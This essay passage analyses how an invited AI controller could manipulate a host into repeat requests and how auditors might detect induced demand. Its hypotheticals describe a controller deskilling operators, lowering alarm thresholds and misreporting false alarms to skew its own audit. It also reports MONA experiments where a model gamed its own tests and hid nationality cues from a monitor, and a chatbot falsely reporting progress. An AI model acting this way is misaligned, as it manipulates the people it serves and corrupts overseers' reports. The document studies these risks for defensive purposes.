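Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. Developers could face a lawsuit over a bad medicine recommendation, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. In Erlei's markets, liability made experts solve the problem, but here it may have encouraged more testing than patients needed. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it varied access to the chatbot, not its caution. Some of the advice may also have been medically sound, since doctors often overprescribe antibiotics.

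Chen and colleagues also followed the patients for some months after the experiment. The fall in prescriptions faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, a single round of advice from an AI with nothing to sell changed what some people asked for after the AI was gone.

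## When is a request still the host's own decision?

Months after a Chinese hospital offered some of its patients a chatbot, those patients were still slightly more likely to have medical tests. The chatbot may have made them want tests they didn't need, or it may have taught them that they needed one. It seems wrong to call the request their own in the first case, but not in the second.

A rule that forbade a controller to influence later requests would treat both cases alike and forbid most useful help. A controller that repairs a fault well shows the electricity company that it can, which makes the company more likely to ask again. Even finding out what people want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people partly form their preferences by making choices, using tools and answering questions. For instance,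 people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore accept that AI will influence preferences, and ask that people endorse the influence on reflection and that developers set limits to prevent manipulation. A host would still need a way to tell which of its requests came from influence that meets this standard.

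### Four tests and 80 requests

Suppose the electricity company could trace each of its 80 monthly requests to a cause. Twenty are for faults that it already sent to outside contractors before the visit. Ten are for recurring faults that its operators used to patch up, until the controller showed that it could repair them for good. Another 20 are for faults that the operators could easily fix themselves, but they send them to the controller because its name is on the form. The remaining 30 are for faults that the operators used to clear and no longer can.

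The table applies four possible tests of whether a request is the company's own.

| Reason for the request | Requests | Did it want this before the visit? | Does it want this now? | Would it still want this if told how its wishes changed? | Could it refuse at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before the visit | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned of a better repair | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
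| Name on the form | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost skill | 30 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Requests that pass** | **80** | **20** | **80** | **60** | **50** |

Judging requests by the company's earlier wishes screens out every foothold, but also the ten requests the company makes because it has learned something. Judging them by its present wishes lets every request through, which is how request-gated authority works as written. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds both approaches in AI development. Developers either fix a set of values as the target or personalise a system to whatever its user currently seems to prefer, and neither allows for change.

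If the company learned about the form, it would clear the box and the 20 requests would stop. If it learned that its operators had lost a skill, it would be annoyed but would still call, because its customers need electricity. Checking only whether the company would still call if it knew the cause therefore misses the requests it has the least choice about. Checking whether it could refuse catches those requests but misses the ones that come from the form, because the company could easily ignore the form.

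If a request must pass both tests, 30 remain, including the original 20 and the ten that rest on something the company learned. This seems about right, but the visit may also have changed the standards by which the company judges its own wishes. Suppose the controller graded every repair that took over an hour as a failure in its weekly reports, and the managers came to agree. When someone tells them where that standard came from, they say they are grateful for it. They may have learned what good service looks like, or they may have adopted a standard that only the controller can meet.

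### Decision problems in which the person changes

Computer scientists often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The process consists of sets of situations and actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score.

This description assumes that the scoring never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action now changes both the situation and the person:

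chance of (next situation, next θ), given (present situation, present θ, action)

Each value of θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, even one the AI takes when the person has a different θ. So Bob can object today to something he would welcome after a month of persuasion.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Bob the believer and ordinary Bob score these actions as follows.

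| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he becomes a believer, while believing Bob wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

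Under one definition, an AI influences someone if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The counterfactual request rate relies on the same kind of comparison and is equally hard to observe.

### Eight notions of alignment

To choose a policy for Bob, a developer has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

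| Notion | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve their judgment |
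| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | Those of one version of the person, which someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

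Under real-time reward, the AI tries to please people as they are at each moment, but it can still score higher by changing them. Over three steps, showing Bob the theories each time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30, so the AI makes him a believer. Under final reward, it does so even if there is only one step, because Bob gives the score after he has become a believer.

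Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one, and restores his belief if he loses it. Initial reward can also push people away from where they started. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that counts only his initial scores makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes. Natural shifts and privileged reward can lead to the same result if they use the ambitious man's scores.

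Myopic reward fails in a different case. Clickbait scores well at the next step but disappoints readers later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, unlike one that looks further ahead. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some reasons for influence, but it also keeps the AI from accounting for the later harm that other influence causes.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", the requirement that no version of the person does worse than if the AI had done nothing. From the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one where any change that helps one version of the person would hurt another. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case it may do nothing, because one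 version of Bob objects to anything else.

A controller that followed ParetoUD could give the electricity company some help, such as putting the fault records into a readable format, because the company would welcome that both before and after the visit. It couldn't lower the alarm threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 if the managers thought beforehand that a missed fault was as bad as 13 false alarms and afterwards thought it was as bad as 36. The change would be a loss by their earlier view, and that would rule it out even if their later view was right. The requirement also becomes stricter as the controller becomes more persuasive, because more versions of the company could then object, and it would rule out almost everything an extremely persuasive controller might do.

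Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general formula could get every case right. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once energised, she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are the same as those in Bob's table. Many people would think that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the scores has to treat them the same way. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that developers could ever collect all of that information.

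These toy examples prove only that each notion can fail, not that it often would. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem. For an invited controller, the bigger gap may be that all eight notions are based on what happens to a person, and none takes into account whether the person could have said no. At one point, Carroll and colleagues assume that the person can't switch the AI off.

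### Adaptive preferences and manipulation

People's wishes can shrink to fit what is available. Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The electricity company's managers, having lost the operators who could clear difficult faults, might similarly decide that a modern company shouldn't do its own repairs. If asked, they would sincerely say that they prefer calling the controller.

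Adapting to circumstances can be reasonable. A runner with a bad knee may take up swimming and come to love it. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. A stricter test for the company would be whether it would still leave its repairs to the controller if its own operators could do them.

Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The controller's name on the form could pass Paul and Sunstein's test, since the operators now find it convenient, but it would fail Pettigrew's if the company would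 have objected beforehand.

Pettigrew's test could go wrong if someone applied it to single requests. Before the visit, the company had no wish to call the controller about recurring faults, because it didn't know anyone could repair them for good. But if someone had asked whether it would like to find out, it would have said yes. The test works better if we ask people about the change in their wishes rather than about each new wish.

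Another approach is to look at what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift while they are giving feedback to an AI, developers should follow some of the shifts, such as those that reflect careful thought, and perhaps ignore others, but can't sort them without knowing their causes. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer one way to sort influences by defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that standard, a controller manipulated the operators if it quietly put its name on the form, but not if it explained a better repair.

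Revealing the influence may not undo it, since people seem to be about as susceptible to nudges they know about as to ones they don't. The company would have to learn about the entry and then decide whether to keep it. A definition based on hidden influence also doesn't cover the 30 requests that come from lost skill, because nobody hid anything. The managers watched their operators hand over the work and may even have approved each step. A controller can therefore leave a host unable to refuse it without manipulating anyone.

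### Armies that come by invitation

International lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A government may invite a foreign army to help restore order, and the army's presence can then affect whether the government asks it to stay.

The Institut de droit international's *Military assistance on request* (2011) sets out conditions for such invitations. The Institut is a private association of international lawyers, so its resolution doesn't bind states. A request must be valid and specific, and must express the state's free will. Even if a treaty promises help in general, the government must still ask in each case. The government can withdraw its consent at any time, whatever the treaty provides, and troops need a new agreement to stay beyond the agreed period. Under these rules, the electricity company's automatically renewed cover would not count as a request.

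The person in control is not always the one entitled to ask for intervention. In 2017, West African states intervened in the Gambia in support of Adama Barrow, who had won the presidential election but was kept from office by his predecessor's regime. Their claim to be acting by invitation relied on Barrow's consent, although his predecessor still ran the country. In the electricity company, the operator on duty controls the incident form. But an operator who calls mainly to avoid a reprimand is acting on a private interest, and the company might not have wanted the call.

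A government that foreign troops keep in power has a reason to keep inviting them. The 2011 resolution prohibits assistance whose purpose is to support an established government against its own population, but it doesn't apply to civil wars. Under a 1975 resolution, states should send no forces to any side in a civil war. One reason is that a country's people have the right to choose their government, and a foreign army could make that choice for them. The company might have a similar problem if it had set up a department during the visit to work with the controller. That department would close if the controller never came back, so its requests would be poor evidence of what the company needs.

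The 2011 resolution doesn't directly settle how much weight to give a request from a government that would otherwise fall, though its requirement of free will comes closest to doing so. Lawyers still disagree about the wider question of when a government can consent, and the International Law Association's *Use of Force Committee Interim Report* (2022) includes a paper on why.

The best-known judgment on withdrawing consent is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in Congo in May 1997, and Uganda and Rwanda then had substantial influence there. He allowed Ugandan troops to fight anti-Ugandan rebels near the shared border. Congo and Uganda signed a protocol on border security in April 1998. That July, Kabila announced the end of Rwanda's military presence, adding that this ended the presence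 of all foreign forces. Uganda argued that he had meant only Rwanda, and that Congo would have had to formally renounce the protocol to withdraw its consent.

The Court found the announcement ambiguous, but held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time without formalities, because the consent was older than the protocol and didn't depend on it. Congo had withdrawn it by 8 August 1998 at the latest, the end of a summit where it had accused Uganda of invading. The consent had also been limited from the start to a particular area and purpose, so it would never have covered the towns Uganda took far from the border.

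Uganda also argued that Congo had consented again in 1999 by signing a ceasefire with a timetable for foreign troops to leave. The Court found that Congo had only accepted that the troops were there and agreed on an orderly way to get them out, which did not make their presence lawful. Similarly, suppose the electricity company decides to manage without the controller but needs six months to retrain its operators, and keeps calling in the meantime. Those calls are part of its plan to stop calling, so the controller's developer shouldn't count them as evidence that the company wants to keep the controller.

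The Court did not treat Uganda's influence over Kabila as a reason to doubt the original consent, which Congo itself acknowledged, so the judgment gives little guidance on invitations that the guest helped to bring about. The case also shows that a host can have the right to refuse without being able to enforce it. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*, the last Ugandan troops left in June 2003, almost five years after Congo had withdrawn its consent. A host can cancel an AI controller's credentials much faster, but if it has lost the skill to do the work itself, it may have to issue new ones almost immediately.

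### When dependence does no harm

Many people depend on things without losing control of their lives. Someone who takes steroid tablets for months may be worse off if they stop than they were before treatment, because their body now makes less of its own hormone. They may still have been right to take the tablets, and each new prescription can be a free choice. People who use calculators forget long division and rarely miss it, and residents of a small town rely on a surgeon elsewhere without feeling that the surgeon controls them. If every lasting dependence made a request suspect, hardly anyone could make a valid request.

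Some regular users of AI also feel more in control than before. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and home and office visits. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes chatbots. Participants most often described a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. The father of an autistic son had learned enough to judge whether the specialists he consulted were any good. Another participant credited AI with better emails, more respect from her colleagues and higher pay.

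Many of these people had also thought about the risks. One worried that he was "getting dumb" after catching himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. They continued because they thought the gains were worth the risks, so their use nearly passes the test of whether people would still want something if told how their wishes had changed.

But Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so the study left out people who had tried chatbots and given up. They also warn that people who feel more capable may not have gained lasting ability. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. People with unstable lives and little support gained the most. One woman with several jobs, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from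 her friends and family, relied on a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. She may have gained the most from it while having the fewest alternatives.

The main reply to the case for harmless dependence is that people in these examples depend on a kind of help, but no single supplier can easily exploit that. A patient on steroids can get them from another manufacturer, and a doctor can reduce the dose gradually. Someone who dislikes one calculator can buy another, and no calculator affects how many sums its owner needs to do. The town's patients can ask a second surgeon.

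The electricity company can roughly estimate how much it would lose by refusing the controller's help. Calling the controller still takes the equivalent of three hours of work, while attempting a repair alone takes one hour, plus ten more if it fails. If the operators now have only a 25% chance of clearing each of the 30 faults a month that they have forgotten how to fix, working alone takes 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5 hours on average. Refusing the controller would therefore add 5.5 hours per fault, or 165 hours a month, and more than 20 of the repairs would fail. If another contractor could do the work for the equivalent of four hours, refusing would add only one hour per fault, or 30 hours a month. The company could then realistically refuse the controller, even though its operators would be no more skilled than before.

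The second contractor has to be a real alternative. If it uses the same AI model as the controller, it may recommend the same unnecessary work, and a fault in the model could disable both at once. The second contractor also needs enough capacity to handle all 30 faults in the month when the company refuses.

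## How can induced requests be told apart from real need?

The electricity company's 80 monthly requests were easy to sort by cause because the example gave the causes. A real company would know only that its requests had risen from 20 a month to 80. To find how many the controller's visit caused, it would have to estimate the counterfactual request rate, the number of requests it would have made each month without the visit's influence, and subtract that from 80.

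The rise alone does not prove that the requests were induced. If storms had doubled the number of faults, the company might be making 40 requests even if the controller had never come. The company may also have learned what the controller can usefully do.

Health economists face the same difficulty when they try to measure how much treatment doctors talk patients into. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, uses a definition under which a doctor induces demand only by influencing a patient against the doctor's own view of the patient's interests, so persuading someone to have an operation they need doesn't count. Ideally, researchers would compare the treatment each patient received with the treatment the doctor thought best, but they can't observe what the doctor thought best. Similarly, the company can't observe what it would have requested without the visit. Even with a good estimate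 of how many requests the visit added, it would still have to decide which of them it is glad to make.

Six methods can help with the estimate.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline recorded before the visit | Any change in requests, skills or settings | Whether the visit caused the change |
| Similar companies that never invited the controller | Changes that affected everyone, such as a stormy year | Which foothold caused the rest |
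| Withdrawal at random | How the company copes without the controller, and whether the habit of calling fades | Changed thresholds |
| Unannounced drills without help | Lost skill and lost organisational knowledge | Forms, thresholds and reasons to call |
| Replay of stored readings | Changed thresholds | Whatever operators do after an alarm |
| Independent review of sampled requests | Needless calls, whether from a form, a false alarm or fear of blame | Lost skill, and faults that nobody reported |

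### Baselines and companies that never called

Before the controller arrives, the company should record its requests, its alarm settings, the share of alarms it refers and how many faults its operators clear alone. It can't reconstruct most of this later, because nobody can go back and test what the operators could do at the time.

Comparison with a baseline can't separate the effect of the visit from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate comes from such a comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites an earlier randomised trial in which the same class of AI didn't improve detection at all, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would have come to depend on it.

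The baseline period may also have been unusual. The FDA, the US drug regulator, describes a trial in its guidance on trial design in which patients with severe high blood pressure had not responded to three standard drugs. Researchers randomly gave them either a new drug or the same three drugs again, and about a quarter of those who got the same drugs now responded. If everyone had switched to the new drug, researchers would have credited it with these responses. Similarly, if the company's 20 requests a month came from an unusually quiet period, some of the later rise is only a return to normal. A baseline of a year or more would reduce this risk.

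Comparing the electricity company with similar companies helps account for changes that affect them all. Suppose similar companies that never invited the controller went from 25 requests a month to 30 over the same period, perhaps because contractors had become cheaper. The same proportional rise would have taken the electricity company from 20 to 24, so 24 is a better estimate than 20 of how many requests it would have made each month if it had never invited the controller.

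But companies that invite a controller may differ from those that don't, by having older equipment, for instance. Research on surgeon numbers had a similar problem, and economists used a statistical method to correct for surgeons' choice of where to work. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove, 1994) applied the method to births, where doctors can create hardly any demand, and still found "evidence" of inducement. One likely reason is that the method didn't properly account for patients who crossed from one area to another.

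The electricity company could check its comparison the same way, by applying it to something the controller can't affect, such as lightning strikes. If the visit appeared to have increased them, the companies were not comparable.

### Taking the controller away

The FDA's guidance also describes randomised withdrawal trials, in which patients who seem to be doing well on a drug are randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. A patient can leave the trial as soon as the illness returns at a set severity. In a trial of nifedipine for a form of chest pain, five of the 15 patients on the placebo left early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug.

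A company with several control rooms could choose half of them at random and stop them from calling the controller about routine faults for eight weeks. Any room could still call once a power cut had lasted 30 minutes, which would serve as the severity threshold. The company could also stagger the starting dates so that a single storm didn't affect every room at the same stage.

If the rooms without the controller do worse than the others, that shows only that the controller is useful. To show that those rooms have come to depend on it, the company has to compare their results with their own from before its first visit.

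Stopping an intervention can itself cause trouble. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* argues that abruptly stopping a drug can provoke a relapse, so patients might relapse after withdrawal even if the drug had never protected them. Similarly, a control room that has arranged its shifts around the controller might have a few bad weeks after the controller stops, then manage well.

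Timing might help tell the two apart, since trouble caused by stopping should come early and then fade. Psychiatrists have tried this and disagree about the result. *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics* cites a meta-analysis in which half of all relapses came within three months of the switch to a placebo. *Does Slow and Steady Win the Race?* analysed 1,388 people from five trials and found that the extra risk, compared with people who stayed on the drug, was not concentrated early on.

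Part of the dispute is about which groups to compare. *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse* objects to comparing people who stopped in one trial with people who stopped in another, because trials recruit and select patients differently. In *Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia*, 10.7% of patients relapsed after stopping in one type of trial and 54.9% in another, but the rates also differed among patients who continued, at 6.4% and 33.1%. The company therefore needs to compare rooms that stop calling with rooms that keep calling during the same weeks, and shouldn't rely on figures from another company's withdrawal.

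A company could also withdraw the controller gradually. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* describes ANTLER, a trial of 478 people on long-term antidepressants, in which those who stopped did so over eight weeks. Stopping raised the risk of relapse, but *Neuropsychological markers of antidepressant action* reports that more than 40% of those who stopped had no relapse within a year. The company might similarly find that its rooms do worse on average without the controller, although several don't need it.

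*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested withdrawal from AI assistants by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks after the ban ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage data from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The company should therefore count requests instead of asking operators whether they make fewer.

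During the ban, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions. Asking around like this is one way a control room could recover knowledge that no single operator has. However, everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may have chosen not to take part.

Outages are unplanned withdrawals of AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages and examined their effect on automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, then rebounded on the third day. Programs already running continued as before, so the traders evidently used AI to write their software but not to run it. The rebound suggests that many traders waited for the AI to come back, so the fall doesn't show that they had lost the ability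 to write programs themselves.

An outage has the advantage that users don't choose when to stop, as *Beyond Code* (2025) points out about sudden losses of access to ChatGPT. The paper also discusses an earlier study of Italian users, which found no significant overall change in their output over a short period but an improvement among the less experienced.

### Drills without warning

A drill can test what operators can do without the controller. On randomly chosen days, the company could make the controller unavailable for routine faults without warning, as Liu and colleagues did with the AI in their experiments, and record which faults the operators cleared. The drill should test whole shifts as well as individuals, because an operator who does well without the controller may still have nobody to ask about rerouting power.

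If the company announced the drill, staff could update the manual and put the best people on duty. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. They point to US airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often the screeners notice.

Records of how well people work with the controller can't replace a drill. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI overstated how well they later did alone. The experiment also randomly varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. The company could use random assignment to look for a foothold that drills miss. If a randomly chosen half of the operators got a form without the controller's name on it for a month, any difference between the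 two groups' requests would be due to the form.

Drills need many faults to reliably detect a fall in an operator's chance of success. In the earlier example, a fall from 85% to 75% was enough to make calling the better choice. With 40 test faults before the visit and 40 after, the company would detect a fall of that size only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, it would need about 250 faults in each period, which is as many as the whole network has in two and a half months.

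### Old thresholds and outside reviewers

Replay takes the least work of the six methods. The company counts how many of this month's stored readings would have set off an alarm at the old threshold of 2.0. If the count is 275, the network is behaving as it did before, and the new setting accounts for the other 455 of the 730 alarms. If the count is 400, 125 of the extra alarms come from a change in the equipment or the weather.

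Replay works only if the sensors' calibration hasn't changed. Suppose the controller had left the threshold at 2.0 but recalibrated every sensor to read 0.5 higher. The alarms would go off as they would at a threshold of 1.5, and the replay would show no change. To detect this, the company would have to check some sensors against a separate thermometer.

The company could ask independent engineers to review a random sample of its requests and judge which ones it needed to make. The engineers should see requests from before and after the visit mixed together, with the dates removed, so that their expectations don't affect their judgments.

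The reviewers will make mistakes, and the company can measure these by adding cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work, and note that clinical laboratories in the US already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results. Suppose the planted cases show that reviewers recognise 80% of needless calls and wrongly reject 10% of necessary ones. They then judge 45 of 100 sampled requests to be needless. If p is the true share,

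0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.45

so p is 0.5, and about 40 of the 80 monthly requests are needless. With a sample of 100, the 95% range runs from about 29 to 51, even if the reviewers' error rates are exactly right.

Needless requests are different from induced ones. Some of the original 20 may also have been needless, and a request caused by the operator's loss of skill will pass the review because the operator really couldn't clear the fault.

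### Dividing the extra 60 requests

Suppose the comparison with other companies shows no general rise, so the counterfactual rate is 20 requests a month. The records show that alarms rose from 275 to 730 a month after the controller lowered the threshold, and that the share of alarms operators refer rose from 7.3% to 11%. Together, these changes account for the rise from about 20 requests a month before the visit to about 80 now.

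To divide the extra 60 between the two changes, an auditor could imagine them happening one at a time.

| Which change comes first | Requests after the first change | Extra requests due to the threshold | Extra requests due to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 53 | 33 | 27 |
| Share | 30 | 50 | 10 |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. If operators had referred the 455 extra alarms at the old rate, they would have made 33 more requests. If they had referred the original 275 alarms at the new rate, they would have made ten more. The remaining 17 come from applying the increase in the referral rate to the extra alarms, so they depend on both changes and are attributed to whichever change is counted second.

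It is more useful for an auditor to report the three parts, 33, 10 and 17, and the effect of reversing each change than to average the two rows. Averaging attributes 41.5 requests to the threshold and 18.5 to the share, which is a reasonable way to divide the increase, but neither figure is the reduction the company would get by reversing that change. Restoring the threshold alone would reduce requests from 80 to 30, restoring the share alone would reduce them to 53, and restoring both would bring them back to 20. A manager who added the separate reductions of 50 and 27 would expect 77 fewer requests, which is more than the whole increase of 60.

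These predictions assume that the two changes are independent, which they may not be. Operators facing 730 alarms might refer a larger share of them because they have no time to check. In that case the new threshold also caused the rise in the share referred, and restoring the old one would eventually bring requests down to 20 instead of 30. The company can test this by restoring the old threshold in randomly chosen parts of the network and checking whether operators there also refer a smaller share.

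The rise in the share may itself combine lost skill, a pre-filled form and fear of blame. Drills and the trial with a blank form would help separate them. But an auditor who treated these three and the threshold as four separate causes could order them in 24 ways. This is another reason to report what happens when the company reverses each one.

### Records of who handed over what

An alarm log can show that operators refer 11% of alarms, but not what they tried before calling. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, proposes a "delegation registry" of the kinds of work a team has handed over. For each kind, the registry lists how much autonomy the AI has, why the team delegated the work and how well it has gone. *HAIF* also recommends making it routine and free of stigma to take work back, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more. A registry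 would have shown which week the company's operators stopped rerouting power themselves.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every handoff have an entry recording where the instruction came from and whether it asked for more authority than the delegating person or system had. The wider record shows who adopted the decision and whether they could have overridden it. These records could expose an instruction that an outsider had slipped in, but not an induced request, because staff with the proper authority made all 80 requests and every entry would look correct.

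*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes a system that comes closer to what an auditor needs. The system would use ordinary workflow logs to reconstruct, for each task, how much work people passed to the AI, how they checked it, and whether they took it back. Nobody has yet built or tested it.

The experiment behind the proposal suggests that a company could miss a growing habit of calling the controller if it only surveyed its operators' trust, and that logs could help reveal it. After each of seven questions about short videos, 56 people at an Italian technical university rated their trust in an AI and said whether they would delegate a similar task to it. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each question, even after adjusting for trust, while trust showed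 no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether people were learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired, and participants were only stating intentions about a future task.

For the electricity company, a useful entry would record what the operator tried before calling, whether the form already named the controller, and what the operator would have done if nobody had answered. The last is a guess, but the company can compare it with what operators do in drills.

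### When there is nothing left to compare

Even a well-designed withdrawal may involve too few hosts to rule out chance. With six control rooms, there are only 20 ways to choose three for withdrawal, so chance would produce the most extreme result one time in 20. With four rooms and two withdrawn, it would do so one time in six. The company could switch the controller on and off in each room week by week to get more comparisons, but operators would carry skills and habits from one week into the next.

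Some footholds also take longer to appear than a test can conveniently run. The kind of fault that only the retired operator understood may not occur during an eight-week withdrawal. But after three years, the company would have replaced staff and equipment anyway, so its old baseline would no longer be a good guide to how it would have managed without the visit.

Comparison becomes harder still once most people use the technology. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to repeat its study of software developers. It asked 57 developers to submit tasks, then randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which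 probably contributed. It concluded that the results did not reliably measure the size of AI's effect and probably understated it.

A trial withdrawal of the controller could go wrong in the same way. The control rooms that depend on it most would have the strongest reasons to refuse to take part, so the trial would make the company look less dependent than it is. If every electricity company had already invited the controller, there would also be no companies without that history to compare with.

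The worst case is a controller that supplies the data for its own audit. Frontier AI companies are a milder case because they choose what to release about their own AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

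Suppose the electricity company counts its faults from the controller's own repair reports. At a threshold of 1.5, about 72 of its 80 requests would be for false alarms if operators can't tell which alarms are real. If the controller reported each false alarm as a small fault it had fixed, the company would seem to have about 170 faults a month instead of 100, and much of the rise in requests would look like real need. To catch this, the company would have to keep copies of its sensor readings where the controller can't change them, and send its own engineers to inspect some of the equipment before the controller starts work.

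## Which rules would keep the controller's authority dependent on requests?

By the time an audit shows that many of the electricity company's 80 requests are induced, its operators may have lost skills that take months to rebuild, so it would be better to prevent the footholds. The developer can try to build a controller that gains nothing from being invited again. The company can also limit what the controller leaves behind after each visit, even without knowing the controller's goals.

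### Rewarding one step at a time

A myopic objective removes the incentive to bring about later requests, but it also removes the incentive to plan. A purely myopic controller might patch a transformer that will fail again next month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the planning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it rewards each step separately:

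reward for a step = immediate result + overseer's estimate of the step's later usefulness

The controller gets credit for replacing the transformer if an engineer expects this to prevent failures. It gets no credit for later requests, because nothing that happens after the step changes the reward.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't written.

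In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only that version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities and to use that hint in its decisions. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

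The overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's decision about the rewritten application, the hidden hints returned. Similarly, an engineer who waited to see whether the company called again before approving a repair would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

MONA's drawback is that a controller trained this way won't learn good plans that its overseers can't understand. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

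MONA also doesn't prevent a single step from earning approval it doesn't deserve. If the controller persuades an engineer that a lower alarm threshold is sensible, it gets the approval immediately and the foothold stays. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps short enough for overseers to judge accurately. For the electricity company, that probably means approving one repair at a time rather than a whole 20-week visit.

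### Answers that nobody reads

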